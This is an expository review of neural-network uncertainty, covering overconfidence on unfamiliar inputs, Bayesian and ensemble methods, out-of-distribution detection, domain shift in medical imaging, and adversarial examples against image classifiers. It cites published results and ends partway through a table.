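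An example with one input and two classes shows this. The confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the logit, through the formula 1/(1 + exp(−logit)). Suppose all the training examples lie between −3 and 3 and the trained network has a logit of 0.5x. At x = 2 the logit is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. At x = 20, far outside the training range, the logit is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995, because the logit keeps increasing linearly. Temperature scaling, which worked well on familiar data, only moves the effect to larger inputs. A temperature of 2 halves the slope, so the confidence is 0.993 at x = 20 and reaches 0.99995 at x = 40.

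Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks become uncertain far from the training data. Each score in these networks is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps and therefore the scores are close to zero, so the softmax output approaches equal probabilities for all classes. These networks also have one fixed set of weights, so fixed weights need not produce certainty far from the data. The straight-line behaviour of ReLU units contributes at least as much to that certainty. The ReLU theorem does not cover the transformers behind most current language models, because their attention layers multiply signals together and their scores are therefore not piecewise affine.

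### An average over slopes

The Bayesian reply puts the blame on the weights after all. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, argue that the primary cause is the missing uncertainty about them. In the one-dimensional case, suppose that the slope is no longer fixed at 0.5 but has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ = 0.5 and standard deviation s = 0.5. The prediction is now an average over slopes. No exact formula exists for it, but the probit approximation, which replaces the logistic curve with a very similar one, gives a confidence of about 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where

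z = μx / √(1 + πs²x²/8)

At x = 2 this gives 0.70, slightly below the fixed slope's 0.73. At x = 20 it gives 0.83, and it stays at about 0.83 for larger x because the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to x.

Far from the training data, nearly every slope gives near-certainty, for one class if the slope is positive and for the other if it is negative. Under this Gaussian, 84 per cent of slopes are positive, so the exact average tends to 0.84. Confidence far from the data therefore depends on how much of the posterior lies on one side of zero, and has little to do with how unusual the input is. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the approximation would level off at 0.9997. Even with 0.5, the averaged network's confidence is higher at x = 20 than at x = 2, where it had training data.

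Kristiadi and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for two-class ReLU networks with any Gaussian distribution over the weights. A Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough, so the method requires little extra computation. A developer can add a Laplace approximation for that layer to a trained network. The Gaussian need not be a posterior, so the theorem is less specifically Bayesian than the paper's title suggests. In the experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues also chose the width of the prior partly by checking that the network had low confidence on images of random noise. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it uses information about unfamiliar inputs that a posterior from the training data would not contain.

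The same three researchers then acknowledged that the bound could be loose. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), they trace the trouble to rates of growth. The average logit grows in proportion to the distance, and its variance in proportion to the distance squared, so the ratio of the average to the standard deviation settles at a constant. They add a random function made of infinitely many ReLU units, placed ever further from the data. Its mean is zero and its variance grows with the cube of the distance. The spread now outgrows the average, and they proved that confidence falls to 1/C for a problem with C classes. Adding a variance of 0.01x³ to the one-dimensional case has this effect:

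| Input | Fixed slope | Gaussian slope | Gaussian slope with added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| x = 20 | 0.99995 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| x = 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

The correction works because its designers assumed in advance, rather than learning from the data, that uncertainty should grow quickly with distance.

### Unfamiliar images are seldom far away

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel brightness must lie between 0 and 1 and multiplying an image by a large number takes it outside that range. However, they also tested images within the range. They multiplied random-noise images until an ordinary network reached 99.9 per cent confidence, then forced the pixels back between 0 and 1. On four image datasets, between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of the resulting images still received more than 95 per cent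 confidence.

Real photographs of things outside the training classes are a milder test. The same researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries, and then showed it street-view photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Its average confidence was 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on the house numbers, still far above the 0.10 that would indicate complete uncertainty among ten classes.

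A detector of unfamiliar inputs relies only on the difference in confidence between them and familiar inputs. The AUROC, a common measure of this, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. In the experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues, the last-layer Laplace approximation raised the AUROC on far-away noise from 11 to 100 per cent for a CIFAR-10 network, as the theory suggests. On real images of unfamiliar kinds, it raised the AUROC by between 0.6 and 2.8 points across four training sets. For the CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, the AUROC rose from 95.8 to 96.4 per cent. The single network of Hein and colleagues had scored 85.0 on the same pair of datasets. Both papers used residual networks, so the way a single network was trained probably made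 far more difference here than averaging over sets of weights did.

The later paper on infinite features reports a stricter measure, the percentage of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold is set so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass. The percentages here are averages over five unfamiliar datasets for each training set. MNIST consists of handwritten digits.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
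|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 28.2 | 17.8 | 38.9 | 72.2 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 28.4 | 17.6 | 34.9 | 71.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0 | 11.3 | 51.0 | 74.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8 | 15.7 | 29.8 | 69.5 |
| With infinite features | 3.9 | 13.8 | 29.6 | 65.8 |
| The same, tuned on noise images | 3.6 | 9.6 | 24.2 | 63.0 |

The Laplace approximation always helped, though usually only slightly. The deep ensemble did worse than a single network on both sets of photographs. For the version with infinite features, Kristiadi and colleagues placed the extra units on the network's internal layers as well as on the pixels, because an image can be close to the training data in pixels but far from it in the features the network computes. This almost solved the problem for handwritten digits. On CIFAR-100, 63 per cent of unfamiliar images were still mistaken for familiar ones, and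 tuning on noise slightly worsened calibration on familiar images.

Mitros and Mac Namee (2019) found similarly mixed results in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained networks on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 or SVHN and tested them on the other five. They compared the ordinary form of three architectures with two Bayesian versions of each, one using dropout and the other sampling weights from a Gaussian fitted to the last part of training. They concluded that the results favoured the Bayesian versions, but acknowledged that the results were not clear-cut. On their measure, which compares the spread of uncertainty on known and unknown classes, the Bayesian versions did better in five of the twelve comparisons.

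A posterior should matter most where data are scarce, and some evidence supports this. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and compared five Bayesian scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs with four that use a single set of weights. The Bayesian scores did better than their counterparts. A hospital with a few thousand scans of a rare condition has a training set of roughly that size, though handwritten digits are a poor stand-in for scans.

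### Disagreement has to come from somewhere

Averaging may help so little on ordinary photographs because researchers measure the wrong thing. They usually summarize an averaged prediction by its entropy, −Σ p log p, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. But entropy mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. With two classes, it is equally high when every set of weights outputs 50–50 and when half of them give one class a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0. Mutual information isolates the epistemic part by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction.

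In the one-dimensional example with a Gaussian slope, entropy falls from 0.61 nats at x = 2 to 0.44 nats at x = 20, so a detector based on it would wrongly rate the distant input as more familiar. Mutual information, computed from the same posterior, rises from 0.08 to about 0.37 nats, so a detector based on it would correctly rate that input as less familiar.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the theorem about distant inputs to dropout and ensembles. It proves that four common scores stop changing as a single feature grows without limit, as when one value in a patient's record becomes extreme. The scores are the highest softmax probability, the variance between predictions, the entropy and the mutual information. The proof requires that every feature affect every class score in the outermost region. The paper concludes that such methods cannot detect unfamiliar inputs reliably,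 but the theorem does not establish this, because each score may settle at a value that indicates either high or low uncertainty. In the paper's plots of a small synthetic dataset, mutual information was lowest around the training data, and the problem was much less pronounced in one ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, compared Bayesian networks and dropout with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel sets how closely a function's values at two inputs are related. When the training data were two small clusters of points in a plane, the Gaussian process was uncertain everywhere far from the clusters. The Bayesian network and dropout were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes, even when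 the team sampled the Bayesian network's weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one of the most accurate methods available.

The study repeated the comparison with images that blended a handwritten zero and one in varying proportions, and with images beyond the pure digits, such as twice a one minus a zero. All the methods were uncertain about equal blends, but only the Gaussian process was uncertain about the images beyond the pure digits. Those images are odd, and dropout did detect the digits 2 to 9, which are a more natural test. The study also measured uncertainty by entropy, so it may have missed some disagreement among the sampled networks. In a further test with photographs, which was closer to real use, a CIFAR-10 network with dropout gave confident answers to many CIFAR-100 images, though dropout at prediction time did improve on the plain network.

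Poor approximations to the posterior could explain some of these failures. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, avoided this problem by studying infinitely wide networks. With suitable priors on the weights, such a network becomes a Gaussian process, and for regression one can compute its posterior exactly.

In a Gaussian process, the kernel determines how uncertainty behaves away from the data. With the radial basis function kernel, the correlation between the function's values at two inputs falls as the inputs move apart. Suppose the function's value has a variance of 1 before any data, and is then observed without noise at a single point. At a distance of one length scale (the kernel's unit of distance) from that point, the variance is 0.63, and at four it is almost 1 again. Uncertainty therefore starts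 high everywhere and falls only near observations, which is what a detector needs. A ReLU network corresponds to a different kernel, in which the initial variance differs from place to place and the correlation between values at two inputs does not track the distance between them. In experiments, the uncertainty of its exact posterior reflected the location of the training data much less well, and sampled posteriors of ordinary finite networks looked similar.

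Suppose, as in a thought experiment from the same paper, that only two functions are possible and that they disagree at every input. A little data is enough to identify the right one. The posterior then puts all its weight on that function, and no epistemic uncertainty remains, even at inputs utterly unlike the data. A Bayesian would call this correct, since someone who knew that there were only two candidates would be entitled to certainty. But a standard prior over network weights also implies beliefs about functions, and nobody chose those beliefs with unfamiliar inputs in mind. Henning and colleagues tested only low-dimensional problems, so how badly this mismatch affects large image networks is still unknown. Their argument does rule out the claim that Bayes' rule alone ensures high uncertainty at unfamiliar inputs.

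### Other numbers to read from the network

For detectors that use a single set of weights, the simplest score is the highest softmax probability. Softmax ignores the overall level of the class scores, so class scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same confidence, 0.67, as class scores of 12, 11 and 10. The energy score, −log Σ exp(z_k) over the class scores z_k, keeps this information and gives −2.4 in the first case and −12.4 in the second. Familiar inputs often produce higher class scores and therefore lower energy, although the training loss does not require them to.

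A second family of scores measures how far a new image is from the training data. The engineer records the values in one of the last hidden layers for all the training images, then measures the distance from the new image's values to each class average or to the nearest training examples. This restores something like the radial basis function's behaviour, but only if the hidden layer keeps unfamiliar images apart from familiar ones. Training a network to tell cats from dogs does not require it to preserve features that are irrelevant to that distinction. Liu and colleagues mention earlier findings of "feature collapse", in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs nearly the same hidden-layer values as training data.

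Developers can also change how the network is trained. Hein and colleagues mixed equal numbers of real and noise images and penalised confidence on the noise. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and trained on that. The error rate on CIFAR-10 changed little, from 8.9 per cent to 8.4 with the stronger version. With the threshold set to pass 95 per cent of familiar images, the share of house numbers that also passed fell from 78 to 12 per cent. This improvement was far larger than any the Laplace approximation achieved on real images, though from a worse starting point, and the network still had one set of weights.

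For CIFAR-100 photographs, however, the share barely changed, from 71.5 to 71.1 per cent. Training on noise lowered the network's confidence on house numbers but not on unfamiliar animals. A detector's average results therefore depend heavily on which unfamiliar images the tester chooses. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared many detectors under common conditions in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that separates "near" unfamiliar classes, which resemble the known ones, from "far" ones. No method was best on every dataset, and the near classes remained much harder to detect. Near cases are often the greater concern in safety-critical applications, because a doctor is unlikely to submit an image unrelated to medicine but may well submit one of a rare disease that looks like a common one.

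### Can detection be learned at all?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that in general no algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar input, however much familiar data it has.

The problem is easiest to see when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's ordinary scans show a certain faint shadow. If unfamiliar scans never show it, the best detector accepts all scans with the shadow. But if half of all incoming scans come from patients with an unknown disease, and all of those scans show the shadow, the best detector rejects every scan with the shadow, including a tenth of the ordinary ones. The training data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm must return the same detector for both, and that detector will be wrong in at least one, even with a million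 more ordinary scans to train on.

Fang and colleagues proved further impossibility results for cases without overlap. They also identified conditions under which detection can be learned, such as when the set of possible inputs is finite and the familiar inputs are cleanly separate from the unfamiliar ones. A detector's success therefore depends on assumptions about what else may arrive. Engineers can make those assumptions more realistic by restricting what reaches the network, for example to adult chest X-rays from approved machines.

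*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the methods in use don't measure whether an input came from the same source as the training data. Confidence and entropy measure how uncertain the label is, and feature distances measure how unusual the input looks in terms of the features the network learned for telling its classes apart. A blurred photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a dog is familiar but hard to label, while a cat–dog classifier may label an unfamiliar aeroplane with confidence if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates the two animals. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that larger networks, training on outliers and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't remove this mismatch.

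Their argument applies to an exact posterior as much as to a fixed set of weights. With more photographs of cats and dogs, the plausible sets of weights come to rely on the same features, so they can also give similar predictions for aeroplanes, even though the training data still contain none. This fits the finding that Bayesian scores had an advantage with small training sets, where the plausible weights still differ considerably. Another approach is to model p(x) itself with a generative network, which is trained to reproduce the images instead of labelling them, and to reject inputs to which it assigns a low probability. But in 2018 Hein and colleagues cited evidence that such networks can assign high probability to images from outside their training set, which is partly why they chose to train on noise.

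## How much is lost when a network is used under changed conditions?

A scan from a hospital's new X-ray machine still has a right answer, so an engineer who has labels for such scans can count how many of the network's answers are now wrong. Measured losses from domain shift range from almost none to more than half of all answers, depending heavily on what has changed.

### What can differ between two hospitals

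The training data come from a joint distribution of inputs x and labels y, which factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a clinic's new retinal camera may produce images with different colours and sharpness, but the same signs still indicate diabetic eye disease.

In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease may look the same in two hospitals but be more common in one. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Suppose that pneumonia looked identical at both, and that a network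 with good calibration at Mount Sinai gave a scan a probability of 0.70. This is equivalent to odds of 2.33 to 1, which are the hospital's prior odds of 0.52 multiplied by a factor of 4.5 for the evidence in the image. At the NIH the prior odds are 0.012, so the same image implies odds of 0.055, or a probability of about 5 per cent. An engineer who knows the new prevalence can make this correction with simple arithmetic.

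The relation between input and label, p(y|x), can also change. Curators labelled the X-rays from Indiana, the third hospital system, by hand after reading the radiologists' reports. A rule-based program extracted the NIH labels from the reports, and the team trained another program for Mount Sinai on 405 reports they had labelled themselves. If these procedures would label the same image differently, no single network can be correct under all of them.

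Moving a network between hospitals usually mixes these changes. Mount Sinai's patients, for instance, were also 16 years older on average than the NIH's. But the distinction matters for the Bayesian argument. Plausible sets of weights may well disagree about images from a new camera, but with plentiful training data they will largely agree on the old prevalence and the old labelling procedure, so averaging over them won't correct the errors that arise when either changes.

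### Features that predict in only one place

Gradient descent strengthens a network's response to any feature that lowers the loss, even if the feature has nothing to do with the disease. When such a feature no longer predicts the label elsewhere, researchers call this shortcut learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-lesion classifier that depended strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink was an excellent predictor. It predicts just as well in held-out images from the same source, so the usual test would not reveal the shortcut. In use, the network should assess a lesion before any doctor has marked it, when there is no ink to rely on.

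Zech and colleagues measured how large such an effect can be. They trained a convolutional network to detect pneumonia in X-rays and used AUROC to measure how well its scores separated images with pneumonia from those without.

| Training data | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | – | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | – | 0.725 |
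| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images but no more than 0.805 on either hospital alone. The pooled score was higher because it also compared images from different hospitals. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives 0.861 without looking for pneumonia. The team also trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from these two hospitals.

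The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore exaggerates how much skill the network lost, since much of the 0.931 did not come from skill at detecting pneumonia. The jointly trained network had the highest score of the three in Indiana, but that comparison is uncertain because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

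An experiment that artificially varied the prevalence of pneumonia supports this explanation. Zech and colleagues drew groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall prevalence at 5 per cent and changing only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same prevalence, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test images. When prevalence differed roughly tenfold, its score on the pooled images rose, but its score in Indiana did not improve.

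### Corrupted photographs and new locations

Controlled studies of changed conditions began with damage that a computer can apply. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the ImageNet test photographs and applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, motion blur, snow, fog and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption c they added up a network's error rates E over the severities s and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network:

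CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}

The mean corruption error is a network's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over all 15 corruptions and expressed as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and the 50-layer residual network ResNet-50 scored 76.7. ResNet-50's advantage was much larger on clean photographs, where it made only 55 per cent as many errors as AlexNet (error rates of 23.9 and 43.5 per cent). Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtracted each network's clean error first, to isolate the decline caused by corruption, and found that years of better architectures had brought almost no progress on this measure.

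Training on the expected kinds of damage may not be enough. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not help with other types. A larger network and more data did help, even with a single network and one set of weights. In tests by D'Amour and colleagues, severe pixelation cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.9 to 19.7 per cent, while that of a scaled-up residual network first trained on 300 million images fell from 86.2 to 55.5 per cent.

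The accuracy a network loses when software adds snow to its images may not predict how much it would lose at a new hospital. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) therefore assembled ten datasets with real changes in conditions. Five of them show the range of tasks. All figures are percentages. For animals, the measure is the F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, averaged over species.

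| Task | What changed | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Animals in automatic photographs | Camera and its location | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Wheat heads in fields | Place and time | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use from satellites, worst region | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Toxic online comments, worst group | Demographic group mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 |

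A network may score lower in a new place because the task is harder there, rather than because conditions differ from those in training. For example, wheat heads are harder to tell apart in densely planted fields. For the wheat and satellite tasks, Koh and colleagues controlled for this by training a second network on a mixture that included the new conditions and testing both networks under those conditions. The tumour figures compare slides from different hospitals, so part of that fall could be due to harder slides.

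They also tried three training methods meant to produce robust networks. The first penalises differences between hospitals in the statistics of the network's internal features, the second penalises features whose best use differs between hospitals, and the third minimises the loss on whichever hospital currently has the highest loss. On the tumour slides these methods reached 59.5, 64.2 and 68.4 per cent, all below the 70.3 per cent of ordinary training, although repeated runs of the same method varied by six to eight points. The methods clearly helped only on the toxic comments, where the best result was still only 70 per cent.

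The collection overstates how often changed conditions lower performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large losses. They list several real changes that caused no appreciable loss, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations. All these scores also come from networks from 2020 or earlier. The scores show that the problem was real and that the remedies of the time did not solve it, but they don't measure how the image models of 2026 perform.

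### Confidence falls too slowly

Lower accuracy would be less dangerous if confidence fell with it. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether it does, using 80 corrupted versions of the test photographs (16 kinds of damage, each at five levels). They compared a single network with several alternatives, including ensembles of ten. The table gives the expected calibration error in per cent for the median corrupted version and for the upper quartile, which the worst quarter of versions exceeded.

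| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout at prediction time | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
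| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling, which easily corrects confidence on familiar data, still helped on these photographs, but less as the damage grew. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median calibration error by three fifths and the upper quartile by little more than a third. Fog lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so a temperature fitted to clean images is too low for foggy ones, and finding a better one requires labelled foggy images. In a test on advertising data with some input values replaced at random, temperature scaling made calibration worse.

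Ensembles did best overall. Their larger size does not explain this, because doubling the filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under heavy corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. On the advertising data, however, the ensemble's median calibration error was about the same as a single network's.

Variational inference, the more orthodox Bayesian method, performed best on shifted images of handwritten digits. But it was hard to train on anything larger, so the table has no ImageNet entry for it, and it performed very badly on the advertising data. Restricting it to the last layer made it practical but removed nearly all of the benefit. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still calls deep ensembles the gold standard for estimating uncertainty and lists calibration under shift among the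 open research problems.

### Equal on the test set, different in use

Several networks with the same architecture and training data can together provide more information than one, because they can differ in how well they handle changed conditions. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. On clean test photographs the 50 networks performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On severely pixelated photographs the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Accuracy on clean images showed no detectable correlation with accuracy on corrupted ones, so a developer could not have used the ordinary test to pick the networks that handled corruption best.

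D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that perform equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. They found this problem in medical systems. Ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, differing only in a random seed, varied more in AUROC on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Two of the ten had almost identical calibration curves for each of the four camera types used in training but clearly different ones for the new camera. A hospital that tested both on its existing cameras would have had no reason to prefer either. Ten versions of a skin-condition classifier also varied in accuracy by skin type, and chance did not easily explain the variation for one type, though the team treats that result as exploratory.

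Underspecification is the strongest argument against trusting one set of weights. Held-out data can reveal and correct miscalibration under familiar conditions, but they don't reveal underspecification, and the arbitrary choice of seed determines how the network will treat images from the new camera. Comparing networks trained from different seeds does reveal the problem. Pairs of the 50 networks disagreed on 24.5 per cent of ordinary photographs of 113 kinds of object, and on 50.9 per cent of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings and positions. Averaging the networks' predictions lowers confidence where they disagree, which helps to explain why ensembles kept their calibration better in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues.

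The argument has limits. Pixelation lowered the average network's accuracy by 56 points, while the seed changed the result by only two or three, so most of the loss was common to all 50 networks and averaging over them would not remove it. Networks can also share shortcuts such as the surgical ink. Because the ink predicts the label in the training data, every well-trained network will tend to use it, and disagreement between networks will not reveal the problem. A developer can also keep a single network and still act on underspecification by testing several candidates on images from the new camera and choosing the best, but this only works for changes that somebody has foreseen and collected data for.

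### When averaging makes things worse

Ensembles are at most a rough approximation to the posterior, and a closer approximation can protect a network less well under changed conditions. Averaging over plausible weights may therefore not be what protects it. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is far more accurate than an ensemble. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a point estimate on ordinary test images. On the most severely pixelated images, the Bayesian average classified 44 per cent correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the point estimate.

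In images of handwritten digits, for example, the pixels near the edge are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on any training prediction and the likelihood p(D|w) does not depend on it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, this weight's posterior is therefore identical to its prior, and each network sampled from the posterior has a random value for it.

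Ordinary training treats the same weight quite differently. The loss exerts no pull on it, but weight decay shrinks it a little at every step until it is close to zero. (Without weight decay it would stay at its random starting value.)

Suppose that noise in a new scanner raises 100 edge pixels to 0.5, and that the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. In a sampled network, the input to each first-layer unit shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5. In the point-estimate network, the input hardly shifts.

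The random shifts don't cancel in the average in a network of ReLU units, as they would in a linear model. For example, a unit whose input should be −0.5 should output zero. If the noise adds 1 to that input in half of the sampled networks and subtracts 1 in the other half, the unit outputs 0.5 in the first half and 0 in the second. The average output is then 0.25, and the later layers receive a signal unrelated to the digit.

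Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same result holds whenever some fixed weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, as it is with black edges. They extend it to convolutional networks, where the condition applies to small patches of the image. The theory predicts that noise should do the most harm, because it breaks such regularities, and that rotating or shearing an image should do little. The experimental results broadly match this. With convolutional networks trained on digits, one version of the Bayesian average was no more accurate than guessing on images with added fog or brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90 per cent accuracy. The Bayesian average did beat a single network when networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified similar objects from another photograph collection, but a deep ensemble beat both.

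Ensembles avoid this problem because each member is a point estimate whose idle weights are near zero. This difference from the posterior helps them perform well on corrupted inputs, so their performance is weak evidence for the posterior itself.

A Bayesian could argue that the weights should stay random, because the training data contain no information about what a bright edge pixel means. The spread in these weights makes sampled networks disagree about a strange input, which helps to flag it, but it also makes their answer worse when the input is only a noisy version of something familiar. That may be why small training sets can both help and hurt Bayesian methods. Raina and Schmah found Bayesian scores better at detecting unfamiliar images after training on a few thousand examples, whereas Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian averages can be less accurate than point estimates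 when data are very scarce, because more combinations of inputs then happen to be constant.

The standard prior is partly at fault, because it gives an edge pixel as much potential influence as one in the centre. Izmailov and colleagues replaced it in the first layer with a Gaussian whose covariance is αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. The prior variance is then only ε in any direction in which the inputs never vary, so the sampled weights stay near zero there, much as they would under weight decay. This made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles in two of the three main combinations of network and dataset. It helped little with convolutional networks on digits, and the average still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. The experiments used small networks because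 even these took hours of sampling on eight specialised processors.

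## How small a deliberate change to the input makes a network err?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a network err. Unlike the effect of fog on a photograph, the change is chosen to fool the network, and against an ordinary image classifier it can be too small for a person to notice.

Researchers usually give the attacker a budget ε, the most by which any one input value may change. If δ is the list of changes, the limit is

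max_i |δ_i| ≤ ε

Digital photographs commonly store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the standard budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by up to eight. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget.

Ordinary training provides almost no robust accuracy at that budget. One normally trained network on the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* classified 94.78 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly without an attack and 0.00 per cent under attack. The zero is partly due to how researchers chose the budget. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attacking Bayes* that the usual budgets became common because they make standard networks fail completely. For handwritten digits, the usual budget is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to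 1, a change that a person can easily see.

### Many small changes that add up

In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Take a linear two-class classifier with 10,000 inputs and the logit Σ w_i x_i. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. All the changes then push the logit the same way. If the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, the total shift is

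ε Σ_i |w_i| = 8/255 × 10,000 × 0.01 ≈ 3.1

The network's logit for an image falls from 1.5 to −1.6, and its confidence in the right class falls from 0.82 to 0.16.

If each input moved by the same amount in a random direction instead, most of the changes would cancel. With weights of equal size, the shift would have a standard deviation of 0.03, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. This helps explain why a network can cope with a noisy camera and still fail against an attacker. A ReLU network is piecewise affine, so the same arithmetic holds approximately as long as the changes switch few units on or off.

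In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed a rival account, in which photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the class, in test images as well as training images. Training rewards a network for using these patterns, and a small change to the image can reverse them. To test this, the team slightly altered training photographs so that a network assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled each with that class, so that the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary test photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

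The two accounts are compatible. The first explains how tiny changes can have a large effect, and the second explains why networks respond to them at all. But they differ in how much hope they give for a Bayesian remedy. Averaging over plausible sets of weights might remove the vulnerability if it comes from weights that the data leave undetermined. But if it comes from patterns that help to predict the labels, nearly every plausible set of weights will use those patterns, and the average will be vulnerable too.

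### Training against the attacker

Adversarial training, the most successful defence in tests, puts the attacker into the loss. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a problem with two parts:

min_w E[ max_δ L(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part looks for the change δ within the budget that most raises the loss L for an image x with label y. The outer part adjusts the weights w to lower the average of these worst losses. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a short search before each update. With the usual ten search steps, each update takes nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

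*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tried to make this cheaper by searching in a single step. It tested the resulting CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its own method had these accuracies in per cent:

| Budget | Unaltered photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.0 | 76.1 |
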